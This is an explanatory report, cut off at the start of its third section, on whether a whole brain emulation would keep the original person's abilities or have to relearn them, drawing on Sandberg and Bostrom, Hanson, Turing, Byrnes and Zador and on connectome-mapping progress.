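# Would an emulated brain keep the abilities of the original, or have to learn them again?

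## What a brain copy is, and where its errors would come from

A whole brain emulation is a computer model built from a scan of one particular brain and meant to work as that brain did. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the first detailed technical plan for it, which is to scan a brain's structure and write software so faithful to the scan that it behaves in essentially the same way as the brain. In this report, "the original" means the scanned brain or the person it belonged to, and "the copy" means the emulation.

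Nobody has yet made such a copy of a human being, and any future scan would contain some error, so we don't know what a copy could do when first switched on. It might speak, read and recognise its friends, it might have to learn all of that again as a child does, or it might do nothing useful.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and fire when the combined input is strong enough, sending a signal onward, usually as a brief electrical pulse. Signals pass from one neuron to the next at synapses, where the sending cell typically releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The synaptic weight is the strength of that effect. In the simplest models, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum passes a threshold, so two brains with identical cells and connections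 can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It shows the wiring at one moment, but in a living brain, activity and chemical signals keep strengthening some synapses and weakening others through processes called learning rules. If programmers leave these rules out of a simulation, the strengths of its synapses, called weights, stay fixed. The simulation may still perform its existing abilities well, but it can't learn anything.

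### Emulating a brain and imitating its behaviour

A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, reproduces the outward results of a system, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results. They put this formally. Describe a system by a state *x* that changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f*, given an input *I*, and that produces an output *O* through a function *g*:

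x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. If engineers tried to repair a faulty copy by training it on recordings of the original until it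 talked like the original, they might end up with a good imitation that had no more of the original's memories than before.

Brains are noisy, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until two runs of the same circuit no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested that a copy's parameters don't have to be exact, as long as their errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy would do something the original might equally well have done, so the hard cases are copies with larger errors.

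### From preserved tissue to a running model

Copying starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, embed it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The brain's activity is lost in the process, along with much of its chemical state. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) note in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that a static snapshot cannot show the momentary effect of neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond.

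Next, an electron microscope photographs every slice. Experts at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's plan thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Images come out distorted or noisy, and some data goes missing. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains that small gaps also remain where blocks of tissue meet. His team uses a generative model to make the tissue look continuous, so the filled-in parts are guesses about tissue that nobody imaged.

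Software then follows each branch of each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The software may fuse two neurons into one or cut a branch off halfway. Both are wiring errors, and a single fusion can give one cell all the connections of another. Correcting these errors used to take so much work that large maps were impractical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing one fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in a 2018 project, compared with 19 minutes in FlyWire, the later project that mapped a whole female fly brain.

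Most of the errors would come from the next step, when modellers assign a weight to every synapse and electrical properties to every cell. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), compares a connectome to a wiring diagram that shows where each wire goes and how often it touches its neighbour, but not how strong the signal is at the contact or how learning changes it. Modellers have to estimate the rest. A well-known fly model, for instance, takes its weights from synapse counts and gives every neuron the same threshold. Better estimates are possible in principle, because in some classes of synapse, the size of the synapse and the types of cell it joins predict a good part of its strength. But Kording and colleagues stress that similar-looking synapses can behave differently. The field also lacks large datasets that pair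 detailed images of synapses with measurements of the same synapses' activity.

A weight error is the difference between a synapse's weight in the original and its weight in the copy. The pattern of these errors may matter as much as their size. If the software makes independent, random errors in estimating each synapse's strength, they partly cancel in a neuron with thousands of inputs. But if fixation shrinks every synapse of one type, and the software therefore estimates all of them as a fifth too weak, the error is shared and does not cancel. A whole circuit may then fall silent or fire out of control.

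Shared errors may be easy to undo. Raising the right gain, a single number that scales all the inputs or outputs of a neuron or a type of neuron, would restore all the shrunken synapses at once. Recalibration means adjusting a few gains until the copy behaves as the original did, and it could not undo a billion independent errors.

Modellers must also supply the learning rules, and mistakes in them could go unnoticed for a while. A copy with accurate weights but faulty learning rules might perform well on its first day, then drift from the original.

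Finally, the model needs a simulated or robotic body to feed it sensations and carry out its movements. This body introduces errors of its own. A faithful copy of a pianist's brain would play badly if its new fingers were the wrong length, and an observer might mistake this for an error in the scan.

### What "as capable" can mean

A copy could be as capable as its original in one respect and incapable in another, so we need to distinguish between innate abilities, learned skills, personal memories and the ability to learn.

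Innate abilities are those that develop without training. Three or four days after fertilisation, with hardly any time to practise, zebrafish larvae begin to swim, dart away from threats and make the turns they use in hunting. Human newborns can do less, but they breathe, suck, swallow, cry, grasp a finger, turn towards a touch on the cheek and look longer at faces than at most other patterns. They also recognise their mother's voice, which they heard in the womb, so some learning happens before birth.

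These abilities depend on a great deal of structure. A newborn's brain already has its main regions, the long pathways between them, its many types of cell, and active learning rules. An "untrained child" is therefore far from blank. A network with random weights would have none of a baby's reflexes and perhaps none of its talent for learning.

Innate abilities also depend on weights, so anyone who expects a copy to start life as a child has to explain why the errors would erase arithmetic but not breathing. Part of the explanation may be that members of a species share their innate abilities, and that these abilities tolerate much variation in wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues note that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ from one *C. elegans* roundworm to the next, yet the worms all crawl and find food. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, was a composite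 of several animals. Modellers could likewise patch the innate circuits of a copy with data from other people.

They could not do that for learned abilities, because nobody else's brain contains them. Skills such as reading or cycling and memories of particular events both come from the original's own experience. But people with severe amnesia can forget the events of their lives and still ride a bicycle, so a copy might keep one and lose the other.

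The ability to learn depends on the learning rules as well as the wiring. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity. An "individual" emulation, one level up, also retains most of the original brain's memories and skills. An untrained learner, with a brain's layout and learning rules but none of its learned abilities, would have the learning capacity of the lower level but lack the memories and skills of the higher one. A copy with excellent but frozen weights might remember the original's whole life but be unable to form new lasting memories.

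A copy might also fail at the piano on the first day, then regain within a month a skill that took the original ten years to learn. Retraining means regaining an ability through experience or practice. Psychologists use the term "savings" for how much less practice this takes than learning the ability the first time. Large savings would suggest that the ability had partly survived the scan, even though a test on the first day found no sign of it.

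### The state of the field in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed work on five species. Their figures, with the neuron counts rounded, show how quickly the maps become less complete as brains get larger.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from around ten animals |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | 140,000 | Complete, for a female and a male |
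| Zebrafish (larva) | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

The newest map is of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research made with the Janelia Research Campus. *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research's September 2026 announcement of the map's publication, describes it as the largest brain map to date. The zebrafish may come next, but *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, an article from the same month, describes the zebrafish connectome as still under construction.

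Recording a brain at work has proved harder than mapping a dead one. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would do it in a mouse. For mammals, then, modellers will have to infer most synaptic weights and cell properties from structure. The same survey found that wiring and activity data from the same animal are very rare, that most models leave out neuromodulators, and that the field has no agreed test of success. No one knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the survey's authors, lists wiring, certain non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity as the minimum, and says that no existing model has them all.

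Recent large simulations of human and mouse brains do not copy any individual's brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to run a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many of each as a human brain has. But they inferred the wiring from MRI scans, drew the weights from normal distributions and kept them fixed. The largest mouse simulation covers only the cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* traces its biological detail to the Allen Institute's general databases of cells and connections. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have fully emulated a fruit fly's brain in a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its goal for the next two years was to emulate a mouse's.

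No one has emulated a mouse brain or a human one. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Until then, arguments about what an imperfect human copy could do have to rest on indirect evidence. There are three main answers. The first is that the copy would keep the original's abilities from the start, perhaps after some recalibration. The second is that weight errors would erase what experience had taught and leave an untrained learner, which would have to grow up again. The third is that the errors would leave a damaged mind, or a model that does not work at all.

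## The view that the copy starts with everything the original could do

People who expect a copy to keep the original's abilities often compare the brain to old software. Suppose a program runs only on an obsolete computer and its owner wants it on a new one. Programmers could study what the program does and write a replacement. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without knowing how it works. The economist Robin Hanson makes this comparison in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview about brain emulation, and he thinks emulation would work for brains too.

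If this view is right, a copy of a French speaker would speak French on its first day, even if nobody knew how brains store languages.

### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined neuroscientists who can model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, but know little about how the brain works at larger scales. For each unit, they need a "good enough" model of how its state changes when it interacts with its neighbours. They take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. Given the same inputs, the model should produce the same sort of outputs as the original, though the details may differ.

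Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by such copies, which he calls "ems". In a talk about the book, he listed three things engineers would need to make an em, and a theory of memory or language was not among them. They would need cheap, fast parallel computers, scans that show which cells of which type connect to which, and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

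The book's website suggests training an em to do some job and then copying it a million times. Hanson likewise wrote in a 1994 essay that copies of an upload need no upbringing or professional training and can start work at once. But both remarks are about duplicating an emulation that already runs, which, like copying a file, adds no errors. They are little help in judging the step from tissue to software, where the weight errors arise. For that step, Hanson relies on his general claim that a model made of good enough parts acts like the original, so that a copy of a lawyer could practise law.

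Sandberg and Bostrom defend much the same idea as a hypothesis. They argue that modellers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules for how its parts change from moment to moment. How a piece of cortex is organised is a separate question from why. For instance, if the brain uses synchronised rhythms to bind features into a single concept, an accurate simulation of the cells will produce those rhythms even if its programmers don't know about them.

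Sandberg and Bostrom accept that modellers would need theories to work out which data matter, and some knowledge of high-level brain function to test the result. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it, and thought it might bring an abrupt jump in capability for that reason. Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that there is a continuum between learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail.

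### How good the copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom's full scale of success starts with a list of parts and ends with a surviving person.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into a map of one brain's components |
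| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a job |
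| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

Anyone who expects the original's abilities to survive is predicting level 5. The economy Hanson describes also requires level 6a, because his ems have to hold jobs. Neither prediction depends on whether the copy is conscious or is the same person.

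Level 5 requires the copy to keep "most" of the original's memories and skills, not all of them. (Bostrom made a stronger claim in a 2005 postscript to an older essay, calling an upload initially functionally identical to the original.) The 2008 plan allows for several losses. Scanning would destroy whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity, so the copy would probably not remember the time just before the scan. Some learned control of the body is stored in the spinal cord. If engineers scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, the copy might need months of rehabilitation, during which its simulated body would be practically paralysed. Scanning the cord too would avoid this and add little work, since the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons. Even then, the copy might have to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

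A more serious loss comes up in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online discussion of a plan to upload a human before 2040. Davidad, the researcher behind the plan, had warned that if the programmers had not worked out how synapses change, the copy might be unable to form new memories, like the patient H.M.

### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Hanson nor Sandberg and Bostrom present their case as a list of premises, but their reasons fit together like this:

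1. A person's abilities depend on the physical structure of the brain. (Partly philosophical, partly empirical.)
2. Only some of the detail in that structure affects what the person can do. (Empirical.)
3. A scan can measure the detail that matters. (Empirical.)
4. Living brains keep their abilities despite constant noise and occasional disturbance. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore, a copy with small errors would keep the original's abilities.

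Sandberg and Bostrom hold that no level up to 6a needs any strong metaphysical assumption. They call physicalism, the doctrine that everything depends on the physical, a convenient but unnecessary assumption. Someone who thinks a computer could never be conscious can therefore still accept that a copy would play chess as well as the original. They do assume that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain's activity affects behaviour.

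There is some medical evidence on whether abilities depend on lasting brain structure or on uninterrupted activity. Some people who nearly drowned in cold water lost all brain activity for a time and then recovered both their abilities and their identity.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term scale separation for the claim that only some detail matters. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, because the small-scale events affect the large-scale ones only in simple ways. In a 2009 talk, Sandberg gave the example of a gas, whose molecules average out into a pressure and a volume. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so modellers have to simulate all of it to predict how any part will behave. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like that. They also cite an experiment in which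 stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small events in the brain sometimes have large effects.

Most experts at their 2007 workshop expected a workable level of detail to fall somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. They disagreed about how much detail an emulation would need to capture an individual. John Fiala, a participant, thought it would need at least the spiking network, while others thought it would also need the electrical state of each cell's membrane.

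Hanson has another reason to expect that most detail can be ignored. In his blog post *Signal Mappers Decouple*, he argues that any device that processes signals must protect them from everything else going on inside it, or its outputs would not depend reliably on its inputs. Evolution selected brains for processing signals, so they should protect their signals too. A modeller would then need to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them, which is a tiny fraction of the physics. He points to the artificial ears that 200,000 people had at the time, which work well enough for most practical purposes without simulating a biological ear in detail.

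This example supports the general principle, but it is weak evidence about learned abilities. An artificial ear replaces a part that holds few if any of its owner's memories, and it sends its signals to an intact brain, which can adapt to them. An emulation would have to replace the part that adapts and remembers.

The 2023 discussion includes a more specific argument about which detail matters. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other fast signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so everything relevant to quick thinking happens in membranes and synapses. One commenter objected that the thinking we care about most takes minutes, which is long enough for slower changes in synapses to affect it. A copy without those changes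 might perform well-practised tasks but fail at anything it had to think through.

Holders of this view are least confident about whether a scan can measure what matters. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of the project. Some synapses, for example, are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor, but they look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. In the 2023 discussion, one participant gave a roughly 70 per cent chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker, because scanners cannot yet label enough kinds of them.

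The easiest premise to accept is that living brains tolerate disturbance. Hanson observes that people still function after a knock on the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can still do most of what most jobs require. An emulation that worked like a person on mild drugs would be good enough for his purposes.

However, the conclusion only follows if scanning errors resemble the disturbances that brains already survive, and Hanson's examples are of a different kind. A drug typically pushes many synapses of one type in the same direction for a few hours, like a shared error that later disappears. It leaves most of what the person has learned in place, so the person can still speak French when it wears off. Independent errors in synaptic weights would permanently alter the stored pattern itself, leaving the copy no undamaged version to return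 to.

### Is "close enough" an assumption?

The main objection to this view is that its holders assume, without showing, that a copy will be close enough to the original. The writer Tim Lee makes a version of this objection, which Hanson answers in his blog post. Lee argues that engineers can emulate a computer perfectly because its designers specified which details matter. He says brains have no such specification, so modellers must guess what to leave out, and small inaccuracies in each neuron will snowball, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

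The weather comparison is weaker than it looks. A model can be wrong about next month's rain and still produce realistic weather, and likewise a copy could say something different from what the original would have said and still speak perfect French. But realism alone would only get the copy to level 4. The original's knowledge is made up of particular facts, such as the French word for "spoon" or a cousin's name, and a mind could behave like a typical human being and still get all of them wrong.

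The physicist Richard Jones makes a similar objection, which Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Jones argues that engineers deliberately separate a chip's logic from its physics, whereas in a brain, processing information constantly reshapes the synapses, and the basic unit of processing is the molecule. Hanson replies that evolution also builds modular systems and that some chips can rewire themselves too. He says one could also call the molecule the basic unit of lungs or muscles, yet engineers understand how these work without modelling every molecule. He adds that most people who expect ems also expect scans to record a good deal of chemistry.

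Hanson's replies make it plausible that some manageable model of a brain would be good enough, but they don't show that a model built from a real scan would be. In 1994 he described a unit's model as good enough if the whole brain then behaves like the original. He argued that such a model should exist because brains are stable against small perturbations, "though it may be hard to find". Engineers can't use this standard to tell in advance whether a particular scan is good enough. Hanson also expected most "proto-uploads", which come close but get something important wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide.

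### Tuning the errors away

People who hold this view answer that modellers can find and correct errors by comparing simulated parts with living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting with small systems whose behaviour is known, such as a retina or a cluster of invertebrate neurons. Modellers would simulate each system at several levels of detail and see how much they could leave out before the simulation's behaviour changed.

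Neuroscientists already fit simulations of single cells to real ones. They inject a current into the real cell and record its response, and a program then adjusts the simulated cell's settings until it responds in the same way. Quite different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a modeller may not need to find the real cell's values. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that the combinations that work form isolated groups, and that a good match still requires fairly precise values for every setting. A random error in each setting would usually spoil the match.

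One suggestion in the 2023 discussion was to test the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it is alive, slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduces the recording. If it does not, they would adjust the method and try again. But an organoid doesn't do anything, so the test could confirm patterns of activity but not abilities. Another participant feared "endless parameter-fiddling", in which flexible models fit the data so well that nobody notices they are wrong. In a 2023 response to the discussion, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes doubts that copying a brain without understanding it will work. He expects uploads, if they come at all, to come from working out what the brain's parts do.

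This kind of tuning also has a limit. Researchers can study living tissue to learn how strong a synapse of a given type and size usually is, and recalibrate the copy to remove shared errors. But each synapse in the original will still differ somewhat from that average, and no one can measure the difference in an organoid or in another person's brain. The original's own synapses can't be tested either, because by then the tissue has been fixed and sliced. The errors left after good tuning would therefore be mostly independent, and the copy would keep the original's learned abilities only if those abilities could tolerate errors of that size.

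Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this directly by training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and seeing whether the emulation still gives the trained response. An emulation that only crawled and fed like an untrained snail would fail the test.

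## The view that the copy would start as an untrained learner

An emulated snail that had forgotten its training would fail this test, but it would still be a working snail, and someone could train it again. On the untrained-learner view, much the same would happen to people. Experience changes synaptic weights, so a scan that gets the weights badly wrong would lose what the brain had learned. The copy would keep the brain's general layout and learning rules, which are roughly what a newborn baby has. It would therefore begin as a baby does, and someone would have to teach it to talk and read.

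No one seems to have published this argument about a scan of a particular person. Specific people have defended its premises, but most were writing about how to build an artificial mind, and at least two expect a good scan to preserve what the original knew.

### Brain models that need an education

The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to saying that an emulated brain would start untrained. In Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he says that engineers who simulate the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, must also educate it. Otherwise, in the interviewer's paraphrase, it will behave like a newborn.

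Kurzweil was talking about a neocortex that engineers design from general principles, but he has also made a prediction about scanned brains. Kurzweil (2000) predicted that if someone scanned his brain and recreated it in a computer in 2035, the result would "act as if he were Ray Kurzweil" once the technology had matured.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram described a case more like a failed scan, in which a brain has adult structure but no personal history. His Human Brain Project planned to assemble a model of an adult brain from published data about many brains. According to Live Science's *How to Build a Human Brain*, the model would skip the childhood growth of neurons and synapses, but it would still have to learn "to sense, act and make decisions" in a virtual world. The project ended in 2023 without producing such a brain, so nobody found out whether the teaching would have worked.

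Both men were describing brains that had never learned anything, whereas a scanned adult has learned a great deal. The argument depends on whether a copy that lost all this learning would be in the same position as those brains.

### Turing's child machine and Bostrom's newborn

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it until it could pass for a person in conversation. He reckoned that sixty programmers might write a program that could do this without being taught in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away, and he wanted a faster method. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could start with a child's mind and teach it. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as educating a human child. He didn't expect the first child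 machine to be a good one. The experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another.

Turing hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In the untrained-learner argument, scanning errors reverse the teaching he proposed by erasing the writing and leaving the notebook. But Turing added that mechanism and writing were, for his purposes, almost the same thing. If that is also true of brains, errors that erased the writing would damage the mechanism too, which is a problem for the argument.

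In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave a similar recipe in terms of the brain. Given powerful enough hardware, engineers would need the brain's learning rules (he thought there might be only two or three), a starting structure modelled on the newborn brain, and a rich stream of experience from cameras, microphones and robot limbs.

He accepted that newborn brains are not blank, and he saw that his plan would be very hard to carry out if every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. He gave several reasons to doubt this:

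- When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features.
- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- Children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over.
- The neocortex has much the same internal organisation from one region to another, and even from one species to another.

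Bostrom concluded that most of the information in the adult cortex's specialised circuits comes from experience and self-organisation, and much less from genes. If he is right, a copy that lost this information would lose most adult abilities but might keep a general ability to learn.

But nearly all of Bostrom's evidence about flexibility comes from young brains. The ferrets were newborn, the Braille readers had lost their sight early, and the children's injuries healed best when they happened early. This doesn't show that a cortex that has already specialised can start afresh. Bostrom also mentioned, as an exception, that people who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can no longer learn new facts. A copy with a badly modelled hippocampus would therefore learn poorly, however flexible its cortex was.

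Like Hanson, Bostrom thought that a duplicate of a trained artificial mind would need no schooling, since it could load the original's synaptic weights. Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, expected the same of copies of a digital neocortex that had been through many rounds of education. On both views, a copy would therefore need teaching only if the copying had gone wrong.

### Where the learning rules would come from

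Steven Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can copy a brain without understanding it, separates what a person has learned from the ability to learn. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he imagines the source code of two uploads. One is a vast list of numbered neurons, with codes for each neuron's properties and connections. The other, which he thinks more feasible, looks like complicated machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables. Engineers would load "trained models" from the person's scan into these algorithms. These models would be huge, unreadable tables of numbers that hold the person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

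An upload of Byrnes's preferred kind would therefore combine algorithms and tables from different sources, and one could fail without the other. If the algorithms were right but the tables were useless, engineers could leave the tables out and run an untrained learner. The algorithms might also be easier to get right. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, Byrnes points out that learning algorithms are much simpler than the models they produce. Many programmers can build an image-recognition network, but hardly anyone can make sense of the hundred million numbers inside a trained one.

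However, the argument also assumes that a scan would preserve the learning rules, which Byrnes gives reason to doubt. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he writes that a map of the cortex's connections mainly measures the trained model and gives only indirect information about the algorithm that trained it. A scan with large weight errors might therefore record what the person learned poorly, and the learning rules even less accurately.

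The learning rules are also what neuroscientists understand least about the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, sorts the brain's changes by how long they take. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds. They know less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and less still about how brains grow and prune synapses over days and weeks. Most simulations avoid the problem by keeping synaptic weights fixed, but a copy that started with badly wrong weights could then never learn adult abilities.

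Someone defending the argument could reply that the learning rules don't have to come from the scan. According to the memo, people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so researchers might work out the rules once, from neurons grown in a laboratory, and use them in every copy with fairly small adjustments. This is a good reply, but the prediction would then require neuroscientists to have worked out how synapses change over a lifetime while still being unable to measure how strong they are, which would be an odd combination.

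### What the genome can and cannot hold

Another premise is that a baby's brain contains very little of what an adult's contains. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador supports this in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) by comparing the size of the human genome with the size of a list of one brain's connections.

The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. Now suppose someone wants to list every connection in a brain of 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand synapses. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. The list has 100 trillion entries, so:

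10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 600,000

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if every letter of DNA described the brain. Other assumptions widen the gap. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, quotes Kurzweil's estimate that compressing the genome's repetitions shrinks it to 50 million bytes. The 2026 memo counts more synapses than Zador does and allows about 100 bits for each, to cover its target, strength, type and position.

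| What has to be stored | How it is counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, compressed | 50 million bytes | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Genome, uncompressed | 3 billion letters, 2 bits each | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Synaptic strengths alone | 100 trillion synapses, 4 bits each | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Wiring alone | 100 trillion synapses, 37 bits each | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fuller description of every synapse | 170 trillion synapses, 100 bits each | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

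(The four bits for strength are an illustration. Zador says only that it would take "a few".)

Experience need not have supplied everything that the genome could not. Genes contain rules for building a brain, and a short rule can produce a great deal of wiring, as in Zador's example of a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Where the rules leave details unspecified, chance can determine them as easily as experience can. For example, shuffling a pack of cards produces an order that takes about 226 bits to write down, without any learning.

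Roundworms suggest that chance matters in real nervous systems too. A list of the targets of a worm's roughly 7,000 synapses would fit into about seven kilobytes, and Zador notes that the worm's genome has room for it. Yet individual worms differ in much of their wiring, and it seems unlikely that they learned all those differences. So the calculation shows that genes cannot specify an adult human's wiring, but not how much of that wiring records anything the person learned.

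The table also gives a reason to doubt the untrained-learner argument, because connection strengths account for only about a tenth of the combined total for wiring and strengths. Zador suspects that brains don't set strengths very precisely, because synapses are noisy. A scan that recorded the wiring perfectly but lost every strength would therefore keep about nine-tenths of this information, and a genome could hold only a small fraction of that. The missing tenth might still contain most of what the person knew, since nobody has settled how much memories depend on wiring and how much on strengths. But a copy with that much of one adult's structure would be very different from a newborn.

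Zador rejects the idea that the brain starts as a blank notebook. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that genes influence the strengths of connections between neurons as well as their layout. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. He suggests that the human circuits for recognising faces are also partly innate, and that people learn particular faces through experience. If scanning errors scrambled all the connection strengths, the copy could lose these circuits as well as its memory of particular faces.

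### Why losing the weights does not bring back the child

Even if the errors somehow spared every innate ability, the copy would still have an adult's wiring. The number of synapses in a child's cortex rises steeply after birth to above the adult level, then falls through childhood and adolescence as the brain prunes connections, partly according to which ones the child uses. The long fibres between regions also gain insulation, which speeds up their signals. After decades of these changes, an adult's connectome differs from a child's in its structure as well as in the strengths of its connections.

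World of Weird Things' *Defining the limits of whole brain emulation* (2010) says that simulating a human brain for research would produce a unique individual, "not a general blank slate". Even birth may be an arbitrary point at which to look for a blank slate. The NESS objects to Kurzweil's estimate because, it argues, no brain exists before it interacts with its environment.

For the copy to start where a child starts, all of the following would have to be true:

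1. The copy has lost the weights that hold learned abilities.
2. It still has working weights for breathing, reflexes, basic drives and whatever else a newborn needs in order to learn.
3. Its wiring has gone back to an infant's, with the pruned synapses restored and the later ones removed.
4. Its learning rules work as they do in infancy, when some kinds of learning come more easily than they do later.

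Large, independent weight errors could cause the first of these but not the others. An error in the estimated strength of one synapse does not restore another synapse that the brain pruned thirty years earlier.

Modellers might manage the second by making repairs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and can do little at birth. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, guides what the learning part learns. If modellers repaired the steering circuits with data from other people, the copy would have a newborn's drives and reflexes attached to an adult's cortex with the wrong weights. No human has ever been in that condition, so we can't infer from ordinary children how well such a mind would learn.

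Inaccurate weights might make the copy perform badly, but they would not return it to an untrained state. If every weight had a random error of one fifth, each would still be much closer to the original's value than to the value a newborn would have had there. To get an untrained learner from such a scan, modellers would probably have to replace the measured weights with the starting values that development would have produced, which nobody has measured in a human infant.

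Anyone who wanted a simulated newborn could do without a brain scan. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a proposal whose author admits to having no expertise, suggests simulating the growth of a nervous system from its earliest stage. It argues that a useful emulation must already model how adult neurons form and prune connections, so modelling all of development may not be much harder. That is optimistic, given how little anyone knows about those processes. If it worked, the result would have an infant's wiring and know as little as an infant, and it would not be a copy of anyone.

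## The view that the copy would be damaged, or would not work at all

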